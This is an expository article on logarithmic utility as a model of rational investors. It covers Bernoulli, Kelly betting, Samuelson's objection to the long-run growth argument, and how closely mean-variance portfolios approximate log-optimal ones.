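# Logarithmic utility as a model of rational investors, and how closely mean-variance portfolios approximate it

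## Expected utility, risk aversion and the logarithmic function

Portfolio theory studies how people divide their wealth among assets with uncertain returns. In one of its oldest models, the investor has logarithmic (log) utility, meaning that the utility of wealth W is ln W, the natural logarithm of W. A 10% gain in wealth therefore adds the same utility at any level of wealth. Such an investor chooses the portfolio with the highest expected growth rate, and some writers have argued from this that any rational long-run investor should have log utility. In 1976 the financial economist Mark Rubinstein proposed a slightly generalized log function as the best general model of financial markets. In 1981 and 1983 papers, Lawrence Pulley found that log investors choose almost the same portfolios as investors who consider only the mean and variance of returns.

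### Expected utility

Early probability theorists valued a gamble at its expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, objected with an example. A very poor man has a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both are right, the ticket is not worth the same to everyone.

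Bernoulli's remedy was to average the utility of the prizes, meaning what they are worth to the person, instead of the prizes themselves. In modern notation, the investor has a utility function u(W) of final wealth W and ranks gambles by expected utility, E[u(W)], the probability-weighted average of u(W). A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility.

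Decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference rather than pleasure, and only some features of the numbers carry meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0 and walking dry with free hands has 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes a choice, so ln W and 3 ln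 W + 7 describe the same investor.

### Concave functions and risk aversion

A utility function is concave if each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, so its graph bends downward. An investor with such a function would lose more utility by losing 50 than they would gain by winning 50, so they turn down a fair bet. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, E[u(W)] is at most u(E[W]) for any concave u. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is therefore at most its mean, and the difference is the most the investor would pay to avoid the risk.

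The size of that payment depends on how sharply the function bends. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, sets out the standard measure, which goes back to John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow in the 1960s. Take an investor with wealth W and a small gamble e with mean zero, and find the sum s that the investor would give up to avoid it, so that E[u(W + e)] = u(W − s). Expand the left side to second order and the right side to first order. The terms in u(W) cancel, and what remains is

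s ≈ [−u''(W)/u'(W)] × Var(e)/2.

The term in brackets is absolute risk aversion. If the gamble is a proportion of wealth, the same steps yield the fraction of wealth the investor would give up to avoid it, and the term in brackets becomes −W u''(W)/u'(W), relative risk aversion. Dividing by u' matters because rescaling the utility function changes u'' but not the investor's choices.

The measure is based on small gambles but also has consequences for large ones. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves that three conditions are equivalent for two risk-averse investors: the first has at least as high an absolute risk aversion as the second at every level of wealth, the first has a certainty equivalent no higher than the second's for every gamble, and the first puts no more money than the second into a risky asset when the alternative is a safe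 one. Crawford adds that the equivalence can fail, for example when initial wealth is uncertain.

### The logarithmic function

Bernoulli derived logarithmic utility from one assumption, that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Written as du = dW/W, this integrates to u(W) = ln W. He argued by analogy that if one man has 100,000 ducats and another has 100,000 half-ducats, a ducat should mean to the richer man what a half-ducat means to the poorer. He recognized exceptions but thought they were rare. For example, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom will value a gain of 2,000 more highly than a poorer free man would.

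For logarithmic utility, u(W) = ln W, we have u' = 1/W and u'' = −1/W², so absolute risk aversion is 1/W and relative risk aversion is 1 at every level of wealth.

Under log utility, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is its geometric mean, which is each outcome raised to the power of its probability, all multiplied together. This follows because averaging logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product. Suppose an investor with 100 faces a gross return (final wealth divided by initial wealth) of 1.3 or 0.9 at even odds. The geometric mean is √(1.3 × 0.9), about 1.082, so the investor is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 108.17, which is 1.83 less than the mean outcome of 110. The Arrow-Pratt formula approximates this shortfall closely even though the gamble is not small. The outcomes are 18.2% above or below 110, so half the variance is 1.65%, and 1.65% of 110 is 1.82.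 The geometric mean is also the rate at which wealth compounds when an investor repeats a bet many times, and the long-run argument for log utility starts from this fact.

The other property is that the fraction of wealth an investor stakes does not depend on how wealthy they are. Final wealth is initial wealth W₀ times the portfolio's gross return G, and ln(W₀G) = ln W₀ + ln G. The first term is a constant, so the best portfolio is whichever one maximizes E[ln G]. If the investor above can borrow without interest, the best stake f, as a fraction of wealth, maximizes ½ ln(1 + 0.3f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.1f), which gives f = 10/3. An investor with 100 therefore borrows 233 and stakes 333, and one with 10,000 borrows 23,333 and stakes 33,333. Each ends up with either double the original wealth or two-thirds of it.

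Bernoulli used the geometric-mean rule to explain why a prudent merchant divides his cargo between ships. In his example, the merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten is lost. The cargo is worth 6,751 ducats to him if it travels in one ship and 7,033 if it is split between two, though its expected value is 7,200 either way. Bernoulli also applied the rule to the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize starts at one ducat and doubles with each toss. The game's expected value is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. For a log investor, it is worth about three ducats to a person who owns ten and about six to a person who owns a thousand. Log utility resolves the paradox only for some prizes, because ln W has no upper bound. If the prize after n tosses is e^(2^n) ducats, the expected utility is infinite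 too.

### Power, exponential and quadratic utility

Log utility belongs to the power family, u(W) = W^(1−g)/(1−g), in which relative risk aversion is the constant g. The formula is undefined at g = 1, but (W^(1−g) − 1)/(1−g), which describes the same preferences, tends to ln W as g approaches 1. The rest of the family shares the constant-fraction property, because W₀ factors out of expected utility as a positive multiplier. Only the log member has the geometric mean as its certainty equivalent. The Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer, in a 1728 letter that Bernoulli reprinted, suggested that utility might be proportional to the square root of wealth, which is the case g = ½.

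The certainty equivalent of the gamble on 100 described above falls from 109.1 at g = ½ to 106.4 at g = 2 and 101.6 at g = 5. At g = 10 it is 96.8, so the investor would rather keep the 100. The best stake with free borrowing falls from 333% of wealth for log utility to 155% at g = 2 and 58% at g = 5. Toda guesses that most people are between 2 and 5, and cites Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott's view that 10 is the highest reasonable value. If Toda's range is right, the log investor is less risk-averse than most people.

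The other utility functions that portfolio theorists use belong to a wider family with linear risk tolerance, meaning that the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion is a linear function of wealth. Toda shows that as investors get wealthier, they put a larger share of their wealth in a risky asset (one with an expected return above the safe rate) if their relative risk aversion falls with wealth, and a smaller share if it rises.

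| Utility function | Risk tolerance | Relative risk aversion | Share of wealth in the risky asset as wealth grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log: ln W | W | 1 | constant |
| Power: W^(1−g)/(1−g) | W/g | g | constant |
| Generalized log: ln(A + W) | A + W | W/(A + W) | rises if A < 0, falls if A > 0 |
| Exponential: −e^(−kW)/k | 1/k | kW | falls |
| Quadratic: W − W²/(2B), for W < B | B − W | W/(B − W) | falls |

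An investor with exponential utility puts the same sum at risk at every level of wealth, while an investor with quadratic utility puts less at risk as wealth grows. If B = 200, the quadratic investor's relative risk aversion is 1 at a wealth of 100, the same as for log utility. With the same gamble and free borrowing, this investor stakes 200 when wealth is 100 and only 100 when wealth is 150. Utility peaks at a wealth of 200, so the investor would prefer 200 to 250. Hardly anyone considers these preferences sensible, but textbooks still use the quadratic function because its expected utility depends only on the mean and variance of wealth.

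### The mean-variance frontier and the tangency portfolio

Modern portfolio theory starts with Harry Markowitz's 1952 paper. According to Constantinides and Malliaris (1995), in *Portfolio Theory*, the accepted rule at the time was to pick securities with the highest discounted expected return. Markowitz pointed out that anyone who followed this rule would hold a single stock, whereas real investors diversify. He proposed that investors weigh a portfolio's expected return against its variance, and that they reduce variance by holding assets whose returns have low covariance with each other, since merely holding many assets is not enough.

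For each expected return there is one portfolio with the lowest variance. Plotted against expected return, these lowest variances trace a parabola, the minimum-variance frontier. Suppose two uncorrelated assets have mean returns of 10% and 5%, with standard deviations of 20% and 10%. A portfolio with 20% in the first and 80% in the second has a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of about 8.9%, so it has a higher mean and a lower variance than the second asset alone. No other mix of the two assets has a lower variance. Only frontier portfolios with at least this portfolio's expected return are mean-variance efficient, meaning that no other portfolio has a higher mean for the same variance.

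When an investor mixes a safe asset with a risky one, expected return and standard deviation both change in proportion to the risky share, so the mixtures lie on a straight line. Tobin (1958), in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, used this line to explain why people hold cash that pays no interest. The steepest such line touches the frontier of risky portfolios at one point, the tangency portfolio, which has the highest Sharpe ratio (expected return above the safe rate, divided by standard deviation). With a safe rate of 2%, the two assets above have Sharpe ratios of 0.4 and 0.3, and the tangency portfolio, with 40% in the first and 60% in the second, has a ratio of 0.5.

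Every investor who cares only about mean and variance should hold this same risky mix and adjust for caution by changing the amount in the safe asset. In the notation of *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets* (Whelan, 2026), an investor who maximizes expected excess return minus ρ/2 times variance holds the weights (1/ρ)Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the list of expected excess returns and Σ is the covariance matrix. In the example, Σ⁻¹μ is (2, 3). An investor with ρ = 5 holds 40% and 60% in the two risky assets and nothing in the safe asset, while one with ρ = 10 holds 20% and 30% and puts the remaining half in the safe asset.

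Textbooks give two main cases in which an investor who maximizes expected utility cares only about mean and variance. With quadratic utility, E[W − W²/(2B)] equals E[W] − (Var(W) + E[W]²)/(2B), which depends only on the mean and variance, whatever the distribution of returns. With jointly normal returns, every portfolio's return is also normal. A normal distribution is determined by its mean and variance, so these determine expected utility for any utility function whose expectation exists. If returns are jointly normal and utility is exponential, the problem reduces to maximizing E[W] − (k/2)Var(W).

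Quadratic utility and normally distributed returns are each sufficient for mean-variance analysis to agree with expected utility, but neither condition fits the log investor. Log utility is not quadratic, and a normal distribution puts some probability on losing more than all of one's wealth, where ln W is undefined. Mean-variance analysis can still be useful to such an investor. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, complains that people often mistake these sufficient conditions for necessary ones. He argues that the practical test is whether a careful choice from the efficient frontier comes close to maximizing expected utility for a wide range of concave functions.

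### Three separate questions

People debating log utility often treat as one question how a rational investor should choose, how investors actually choose, and whether a simpler rule gives the same portfolio.

Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how people should choose, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four standing challenges to it, including unbounded value and attitudes to risk. Even someone who accepts the theory and assumes a concave utility function needs a further argument for choosing the logarithm.

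How investors actually choose is an empirical question. People violate expected utility in many real decisions, but this does not settle whether they should. Likewise, a proof that log utility is rational would not be evidence that anyone has it.

Whether a mean-variance rule reproduces the log investor's portfolio can be settled by calculation, without assuming that log utility is rational or common. Pulley's 1983 paper, *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility*, addressed only this question. It compared the two kinds of portfolio on historical security returns and found them virtually identical in many cases. That result depends on the assets and the holding period, not on investors' actual preferences.

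## The long-run growth argument for logarithmic utility and Samuelson's objection

Bernoulli defended the logarithm as a measure of what money is worth to people. A second defense, which appeared in the 1950s, does not depend on what money is worth to them. An investor who reinvests everything and maximizes expected log wealth each round will almost certainly end up richer than one who does anything substantially different. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but the economist Paul Samuelson argued, from the 1960s until letters he wrote in 2008, that it gives people with other tastes no reason to invest this way.

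### How compounding produces the logarithm

An investor who reinvests all their wealth each round has Wₙ = W₀ × G₁ × G₂ × … × Gₙ after n rounds, where Gₜ is the gross return in round t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln(Wₙ/W₀) = ln G₁ + … + ln Gₙ. If the rounds are independent and offer the same odds each time, the law of large numbers implies that the average of this sum per round converges to E[ln G] with probability 1. If two investors have different values of E[ln G], the gap between their log wealths therefore grows roughly in proportion to n, and the ratio of the wealth of the investor with the higher value to that of the other goes to infinity.

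Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, reached this result from communication theory. Kelly imagined a gambler whose private wire carries the results of baseball games early, with occasional errors, while he can still bet on them at even money. Betting everything on each message gives the highest expected wealth, but a gambler who keeps doing so goes broke with probability 1. Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction of his wealth on each bet and found the fraction with the highest growth rate. That rate equals the wire's rate of information transmission, as Shannon defined it.

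Kelly stated that the logarithm has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. It appears because logs add up over repeated bets when winnings are reinvested. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected payoff, and he will almost surely get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* restates Kelly's argument as a difference between averaging over time and averaging over possible outcomes, which is the starting point of ergodicity economics.

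Latané's doctoral thesis, *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (1957), which preceded a better-known 1959 article, turned the same idea into advice for portfolio managers. Latané's manager faces the same table of possible returns every year and reinvests all gains. Because the manager can't know in advance which portfolio will earn the most, Latané proposed aiming for the greatest probability of ending with more money than any other specified strategy would have given. Latané argued that maximizing the geometric mean return achieves this when choices repeat and their effects accumulate.

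Kelly had compared the gambler only with others who also stake fixed fractions. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman allowed the rival any strategy, including one that reacts to past results. If the rival's total shortfall in expected log return grows without limit, the log investor's wealth divided by the rival's goes to infinity almost surely. Strategies with such a shortfall are "essentially different" from the log strategy. A rival who bets wildly for a thousand rounds without going broke and then copies the log investor does not meet this condition, because the shortfall stops growing. Breiman also proved that, in the limit of large targets, no strategy reaches a wealth target in fewer rounds on average than the log strategy.

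The argument requires reinvestment, stakes that the investor can scale, and known odds. The mathematician Edward Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, notes that the results still hold when opportunities change and there is some dependence between periods. The argument also assumes that a rational investor wants above all to end ahead almost surely, which no theorem establishes.

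### The Kelly fraction for a 60% coin

Take an even-money bet that the investor wins with probability 0.6, and let f be the fraction of wealth they stake each round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the expected log return is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2, so the Kelly fraction is a fifth of wealth. At that stake the expected log return is 0.0201, so wealth grows by about 2.0% a round in the long run and doubles roughly every 34 rounds. For any even-money bet with a winning probability p above one half, the same steps give f = 2p − 1.

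Staking more than this raises expected wealth but lowers the growth rate. The growth rate falls to zero at a stake of about 0.39, and above that wealth almost surely shrinks toward zero, even though each bet is favorable.

With a finite target or a finite number of rounds, the Kelly fraction is no longer exactly optimal, even for the goals that Breiman considered. Breiman conjectured that the fastest way to reach a fixed sum, on average, is to make Kelly bets whenever wealth is below a threshold, and otherwise to stake enough to reach the sum with one win. Fifty years later, *How Not to Win a Million Dollars* (Hayes, 2011) gave a counterexample.

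### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), Samuelson accepted the theorem but rejected as a false corollary the claim that, because the log policy almost certainly gives a better outcome, it must have higher expected utility than any other policy once the horizon is long enough. For power utility with any relative risk aversion other than 1, the log policy is suboptimal at every horizon, and it never becomes a good approximation to the optimal policy.

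The 60% coin shows why. An investor with relative risk aversion 2 has utility −1/W and so minimizes E[1/W]. With one round left, the investor chooses f to minimize 0.6/(1 + f) + 0.4/(1 − f). Current wealth doesn't affect the choice because it only rescales the sum. The minimum is 0.9899, reached when (1 + f)/(1 − f) = √1.5, or f = 0.101. With two rounds left, the last round will multiply E[1/W] by 0.9899 whatever happens in the next one, so the next choice is the same problem again. The same reasoning applies to any number of rounds, so the investor should stake 0.101 of wealth at every horizon. This policy is myopic, meaning that it treats each period as if it were the last.

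If this investor bets the Kelly stake, the sum is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. E[1/W] then stays at its starting value through any number of rounds, so Kelly betting is worth the same to this investor as never betting. At a stake of 0.101, the certainty equivalent rises by 1.0% a round, and a hundred rounds are worth as much as 2.76 times initial wealth held with certainty.

Investors who are less risk-averse than the log investor also lose, because the log investor's stake is too small for them. The table gives the percentage change in the certainty equivalent per round for several stakes. Each column has its maximum in a different row.

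| Stake | Risk aversion 0 (expected wealth) | Risk aversion ½ | Risk aversion 1 (log; also the long-run growth rate) | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.101 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | **1.0** |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | **2.0** | 0 |
| 0.385 | 7.7 | **4.0** | 0.1 | −7.7 |
| 1 | **20.0** | −28.0 | −100 | −100 |

Samuelson opens *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a 1979 paper in words of one syllable, by conceding that the log investor will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars". This does not weaken his objection, because he did not rank gambles by who ends up ahead. In the 1960s, he had attacked the related belief that an insurance company reduces its risk by doubling the number of ships it insures, in *Risk and Uncertainty*.

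Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the Log-Normal Approximation to Optimal Portfolio Decision Making*, showed that the central limit theorem cannot be used to answer Samuelson's objection. Over many rounds ln W is a sum of many independent terms, so its distribution looks more and more normal, but treating wealth as lognormal can still give the wrong expected values. For the Kelly bettor on the 60% coin, with initial wealth as the unit, the lognormal distribution with the right mean and variance of ln W gives E[1/W] = 0.67 after a thousand rounds, while the true value is 1. The error grows with the horizon, even though the fit near the middle of the distribution keeps improving.

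### Why both statements are true

Wealth can grow without limit almost surely while E[1/W] never falls, because the two properties depend on different parts of the distribution.

Almost-sure growth describes typical outcomes. After 100 rounds at the Kelly stake, the median bettor has won 60 times and has about 7.5 times their initial wealth. For a typical bettor, 1/W goes to zero, but the average of 1/W also includes bettors with long runs of bad luck, whose wealth is close to zero and whose 1/W is very large. Each win has probability 0.6 and divides 1/W by 1.2, so it contributes a factor of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 to the average, and each loss contributes 0.4/0.8, which is also 0.5. The contribution of each number of wins to E[1/W] therefore equals its probability with a fair coin, so a person with utility −1/W who bets at the Kelly stake weighs the outcomes as if the coin had no edge.

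The chance of 50 or fewer wins in 100 rounds is 2.7%, but these outcomes make up 54% of E[1/W]. In 1,000 rounds the chance of 500 or fewer wins is about one in ten billion, and these outcomes still make up about half. As the number of rounds grows, such outcomes become rarer, but they also become worse at exactly the rate needed to offset their rarity.

E[1/W] = 1 also follows from one of Breiman's theorems. Breiman showed that the wealth of any rival divided by the log investor's wealth has a limit whose expected value is at most 1, and *Optimal strategies for repeated games* proves the same bound for every finite round. For the 60% coin, a rival who stakes f has an expected ratio of 0.5(1 + f) + 0.5(1 − f) = 1 in each round, whatever f is. If the rival never bets, the ratio is 1/W. Breiman's readers take this theorem as a sign of the log strategy's superiority, but it also proves that an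 investor with utility −1/W finds the strategy no better than not betting.

One can reasonably doubt that anyone's preferences should depend on a one-in-ten-billion event. That doubt applies to all utility functions that fall without limit near zero wealth, including log utility. But such events don't explain the result at short horizons. A single round has no remote tails, and the investor with relative risk aversion 2 already prefers betting 0.101 of wealth to betting 0.2.

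### Markowitz and the utility of a growth rate

Markowitz concluded in 1955–56 that an investor who reinvests everything for the long run should maximize expected log wealth, and he kept to that view after reading Samuelson. He wrote about the question in *Investment for the Long Run* (1976). *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba 2016) quotes his later argument that if one portfolio has a higher expected log return than another, then with probability 1 there comes a time after which an investor in the first portfolio stays ahead forever. Markowitz thought it fair to say that the first portfolio does better in the long run, but he added that this need not settle what someone with a finite life and spending needs should do.

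He also identified the source of his disagreement with Samuelson. Samuelson keeps the utility function of final wealth fixed as the game gets longer, and under that assumption the log policy never becomes nearly optimal. If the fixed utility function instead applies to the achieved growth rate, (1/n) ln(Wₙ/W₀), the log policy is asymptotically optimal. This is correct, because the achieved rate converges to E[ln G], so any increasing function of it is eventually highest for the investor with the highest E[ln G].

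It is unclear why an investor should keep the same utility function of growth rates at every horizon. Losing nine tenths of one's final wealth lowers the growth rate by about 23 percentage points a round over 10 rounds, but by only 0.23 points over 1,000. An investor with a fixed utility of growth rates would barely mind the second loss, although both leave them with a tenth of the money they would have had to spend. Samuelson called the criterion of average compound return arbitrary, and he seems to be right for an investor who is saving to buy something.

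Markowitz's weaker advice to cautious investors holds up better. He warned them against going further up the mean-variance frontier than the growth-optimal point, since they would take on more short-run volatility for no more long-run growth. Anyone whose relative risk aversion is at least 1 can accept this advice, but an investor with risk aversion ½ cannot, and would knowingly stake more than the growth-optimal amount on the 60% coin, 0.385 of wealth.

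### Thorp and log utility as a prescription

Thorp, who had used Kelly betting at blackjack, agreed with Samuelson that the corollary is false and was puzzled that anyone had believed it. He offered log utility only as a prescription for reaching a stated goal, not as a description or prediction of behavior. If the goal is to be almost surely ahead of essentially different strategies, or to reach a large target soonest, the way to do it is to maximize expected log wealth. He thought one of these goals was right for most institutional portfolio managers and for rich families who spend little of their wealth.

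Samuelson also objected to the goal itself, because choosing whichever action has the greater probability of a higher result can produce a circular ranking. Thorp illustrated this with three dice. The first has a 3 on every face, the second has four 4s and two 1s, and the third has two 5s and four 2s. The second die beats the first with probability 2/3, the third beats the second with probability 5/9, and the first beats the third with probability 2/3. Thorp replied that the circularity disappears if "greater probability" is replaced by "certainty", and nearly disappears if the probabilities are close to 1. If X beats Y with probability 1 − a and Y beats Z with probability 1 − b, then X beats Z with probability at least 1 − (a + b).

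How much this helps depends on how many rounds it takes before one strategy is almost certain to be ahead. On the 60% coin, a bettor who stakes 0.2 of their wealth is ahead of one who stakes 0.101 with a probability of about 70% after 100 rounds and 94% after 1,000. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 70% each, Thorp's bound guarantees only that A beats C with probability at least 40%, so the comparisons can still form a circle. Thorp wrote that much work remained to be done on the speed of convergence. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* later found that the "long run" can be very long for risky business ventures and undiversified speculative stocks, and moderate when risk is low.

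Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with a 14% edge, repeated 1,000 times from a starting wealth of 1,000. The Kelly bettor finished with more than 100 times the initial wealth in 166 runs, and the half-Kelly bettor, who stakes half as much, did so in one run. But the Kelly bettor finished no richer than at the start in 130 runs, compared with 46 for the half-Kelly bettor, and had 18 left in the worst run.

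Thorp also cited a private institution that used the Kelly criterion to size its hedges between convertible securities and common stock. It gained 102.9% from November 1969 to the end of 1973, while the Dow Jones average fell 0.5%. Of 200 completed hedges, 190 made money and four lost. This record is weak evidence for the sizing rule, because the hedges lost so rarely that a wide range of stakes would have done well, and Thorp gave no comparison with another rule.

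His reply therefore holds, but it concedes the point at issue. If log utility is the right guide only for people whose overriding aim is growth, rationality does not require it. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) interprets the dispute the same way, saying that Samuelson objected to the claim that Kelly betting suits all investors, not to Kelly's result. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, accept the growth theorem but call the Kelly strategy rather aggressive, and discuss criteria that trade growth against security. Some of these lead to fractional Kelly betting, the common practice of staking a set portion of the Kelly fraction. On the 60% coin, half-Kelly means betting 0.1 of wealth, which is almost exactly what Samuelson's investor with risk aversion 2 would choose, and it keeps three quarters of the growth rate.

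### Luenberger and preferences over the tail

The most ambitious reply is Luenberger's *A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems* (1993), which tries to derive the log criterion from preferences. It starts from an investor who ranks infinite sequences of wealth instead of wealth at one date. The key assumption is that only the tail matters, so changing finitely many terms never changes a sequence's rank. The ranking extends to random sequences by treating two of them as equal when they are equal with probability 1, which requires none of the axioms behind expected utility. Luenberger then considers utilities that are limits of some function of wealth and time. Under suitable conditions, a "simple" utility must depend only on the expected log return, whatever the function. A "compound" utility, which measures how wealth fluctuates around its trend,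 depends on the mean and variance of the log return. *Optimal Portfolio Decision Making Where the Horizon is Infinite* had already shown that the log policy is optimal when utility depends only on the tail.

This answers Samuelson on his own terms, because it derives the log rule from a preference at an infinite horizon. Its weakness is the tail assumption. If utility depends only on the growth rate, an investor who gives away 99% of their wealth today and then follows the log policy is exactly as well off as one who keeps it. An investor could also bet in any way that avoids ruin for the next million rounds, then switch to the log policy with no loss of utility. Such a preference therefore gives no guidance on how much to bet tomorrow, which the growth argument was meant to provide.

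The compound case also does not single out log utility. It allows any trade-off between the mean and variance of log returns, so on the 60% coin every stake between 0 and 0.2 is defensible, including 0.101. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* applies another long-run criterion to the same bet, the mean of log growth divided by its standard deviation. This ratio is highest as the stake shrinks to zero, so under this criterion it is best not to bet at all.

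### Unbounded utility

A log investor would give up almost anything to play a St Petersburg game whose prizes grow fast enough. Markowitz therefore required utility to be bounded, and believed that the long-run argument would then hold. An upper bound alone is not enough, because the log policy fails at every horizon for the function −1/W, which is bounded above. Samuelson showed that if utility is also finite at zero wealth, many fixed stakes approach the same upper limit of utility as the number of rounds grows. On the 60% coin, any fixed stake between 0 and about 0.39 sends wealth to infinity and so utility to its upper limit. The Kelly stake does become nearly optimal, but so do the other fixed stakes in this range. The true optimum varies with wealth, usually with more risk than the log investor takes at low wealth and less at high wealth.

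Thorp's answer to the St Petersburg problem was that no real gamble has unlimited prizes. This matters because the logarithm rises so slowly that realistic limits on prizes keep their utility small. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility and 100,000 dollars could buy a 1% chance of multiplying their wealth ten billion times, to a quadrillion dollars, which is more than all the wealth in the world. They would pay about a fifth of their wealth for it, which is a lot but not absurd.

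The lower end of log utility causes more trouble in practice, because ln W falls to minus infinity as wealth goes to zero. A log investor must reject any gamble with a positive chance of total loss, even if that chance is one in a trillion and the possible gain is enormous. Thorp observed that people run small risks of death every day, so nobody's utility can work like this. He proposed counting a person's own economic value as part of their wealth, so that losing all their cash would not reduce their wealth to zero. This turns log utility into generalized log utility with a positive constant, so relative risk aversion rises toward 1 as people get richer. Rubinstein adopted a function of the same form for different reasons, related to how prices form in a market.

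### Do log investors end up owning the market?

A last version of the growth argument describes markets rather than advising investors. Even if nobody ought to have log utility, investors who have it might come to hold most of the wealth, and market prices would then reflect their preferences. Lawrence Blume and David Easley developed this idea in their 1992 paper *Evolution and Market Behavior*.

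The mechanism is easiest to follow in a market where each claim pays out in only one state of the world. Suppose everyone reinvests the same share of their wealth. Let a(s) be the fraction of an investor's spending that goes on claims to state s, and m(s) the fraction for the market as a whole. When state s occurs, the investor's share of total wealth is multiplied by a(s)/m(s). The expected log of this factor is highest when a(s) equals the true probability of each state, which is how a log investor with correct beliefs spends. The expected log change in that investor's share is never negative, however the others divide their spending. Kelly had found the same rule for racetrack betting, showing that a gambler facing no track take should bet in proportion to the probabilities and ignore the posted odds.

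Selection can be very slow. Suppose total wealth rises by 30% or falls by 10% each period with equal probability, and log investors own nearly all of it. A small investor with relative risk aversion 2 and correct beliefs will spend about 55% of their money on claims that pay in the bad state. Their share of wealth then shrinks by about 0.4% a period and halves in roughly 160 periods, or roughly 160 years if periods are annual.

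The argument also depends on correct beliefs and, even more, on equal saving, and both conditions are easily broken. A log investor with wrong beliefs divides wealth among assets in the wrong proportions and can lose to an investor with another utility function whose proportions happen to be closer to the correct ones. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) let investors choose how much to save in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every state. Two investors with the same beliefs and the same patience then trade until the ratio of their marginal utilities of consumption is constant across all dates and states. If total consumption stays between fixed positive limits, neither can be driven out, whatever their attitudes to risk, because one investor's consumption could go to zero only if the other's did too, which the lower limit rules out.

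In an economy that grows without limit they do matter, but they don't favor logarithmic utility in particular. With power utility, marginal utility is consumption raised to the power −g, so a constant ratio of marginal utilities means that the log investor's consumption (g = 1) grows in proportion to the square of the consumption of an investor with g = 2, and the log investor's share goes to one. But by the same algebra, an investor with g = ½ has consumption proportional to the square of the log investor's, so the log investor's share goes to zero.

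## Rubinstein's case for the generalized logarithmic model

Log utility may be useful because it makes a model of a whole market solvable, even if rational investors need not have it and markets do not select for it. Rubinstein (1976) makes this argument in *The Strong Case for the Generalized Logarithmic Utility Model*. Investors in his model trade in complete markets, and each has utility ln(A + C) at every date, where C is consumption and A is a constant that may differ between investors.

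Thirty years later, in *A History of the Theory of Investments*, Rubinstein (2006) explained his aim. In what he calls the standard finance model, investors maximize the sum, over all dates, of the expected utility of their consumption, and prices adjust until supply equals demand. For most utility functions, nobody can solve this model exactly. Rubinstein wanted the richest version that still has formulas for every decision and price, and he argued that generalized log utility gives such a version. He did not argue that a rational person must have log preferences, and his case does not depend on the long-run growth theorem. His case therefore can't show that real investors have these preferences either.

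### The seven properties

Rubinstein's 2006 summary lists seven properties of the model.

1. Absolute risk aversion falls as an investor gets richer. Relative risk aversion may rise, stay constant or fall, and the direction can differ from one investor to another.
2. Nothing is assumed about the probability distribution of security returns, either across securities or over time.
3. Investors may differ in initial wealth, length of life, patience, attitude to risk and beliefs.
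4. There are explicit formulas for each investor's consumption and portfolio, and for the way investors divide total consumption among themselves (the sharing rule).
5. Investors have reasons to hold options and default-free bonds of several maturities.
6. The model solves the aggregation problem, meaning that prices are the same as if one investor with known tastes and beliefs owned everything.
7. The movement of security prices over time is a result of the model. It includes simple necessary and sufficient conditions for the market portfolio to follow a random walk, and for the term structure of interest rates to be unbiased, meaning that bonds of all maturities have the same expected return over the next period.

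### Restricting tastes instead of returns

The second property sets the model apart from most of portfolio theory. French (2006), in a review of *A History of the Theory of Investments*, divides the field into models that restrict investors' tastes and models that restrict their beliefs about returns. The second group includes the work of Markowitz, William Sharpe and Robert Merton. Its best-known model is the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), in which an asset's expected return depends on its covariance with the market portfolio, which holds every risky asset in proportion to its market value. A common justification for the CAPM assumes that returns are jointly normal. French quotes the 1977 version of Rubinstein's paper, which attributes the popularity of such models to inherited habits of thought that made people "cling stubbornly to superannuated ideas".

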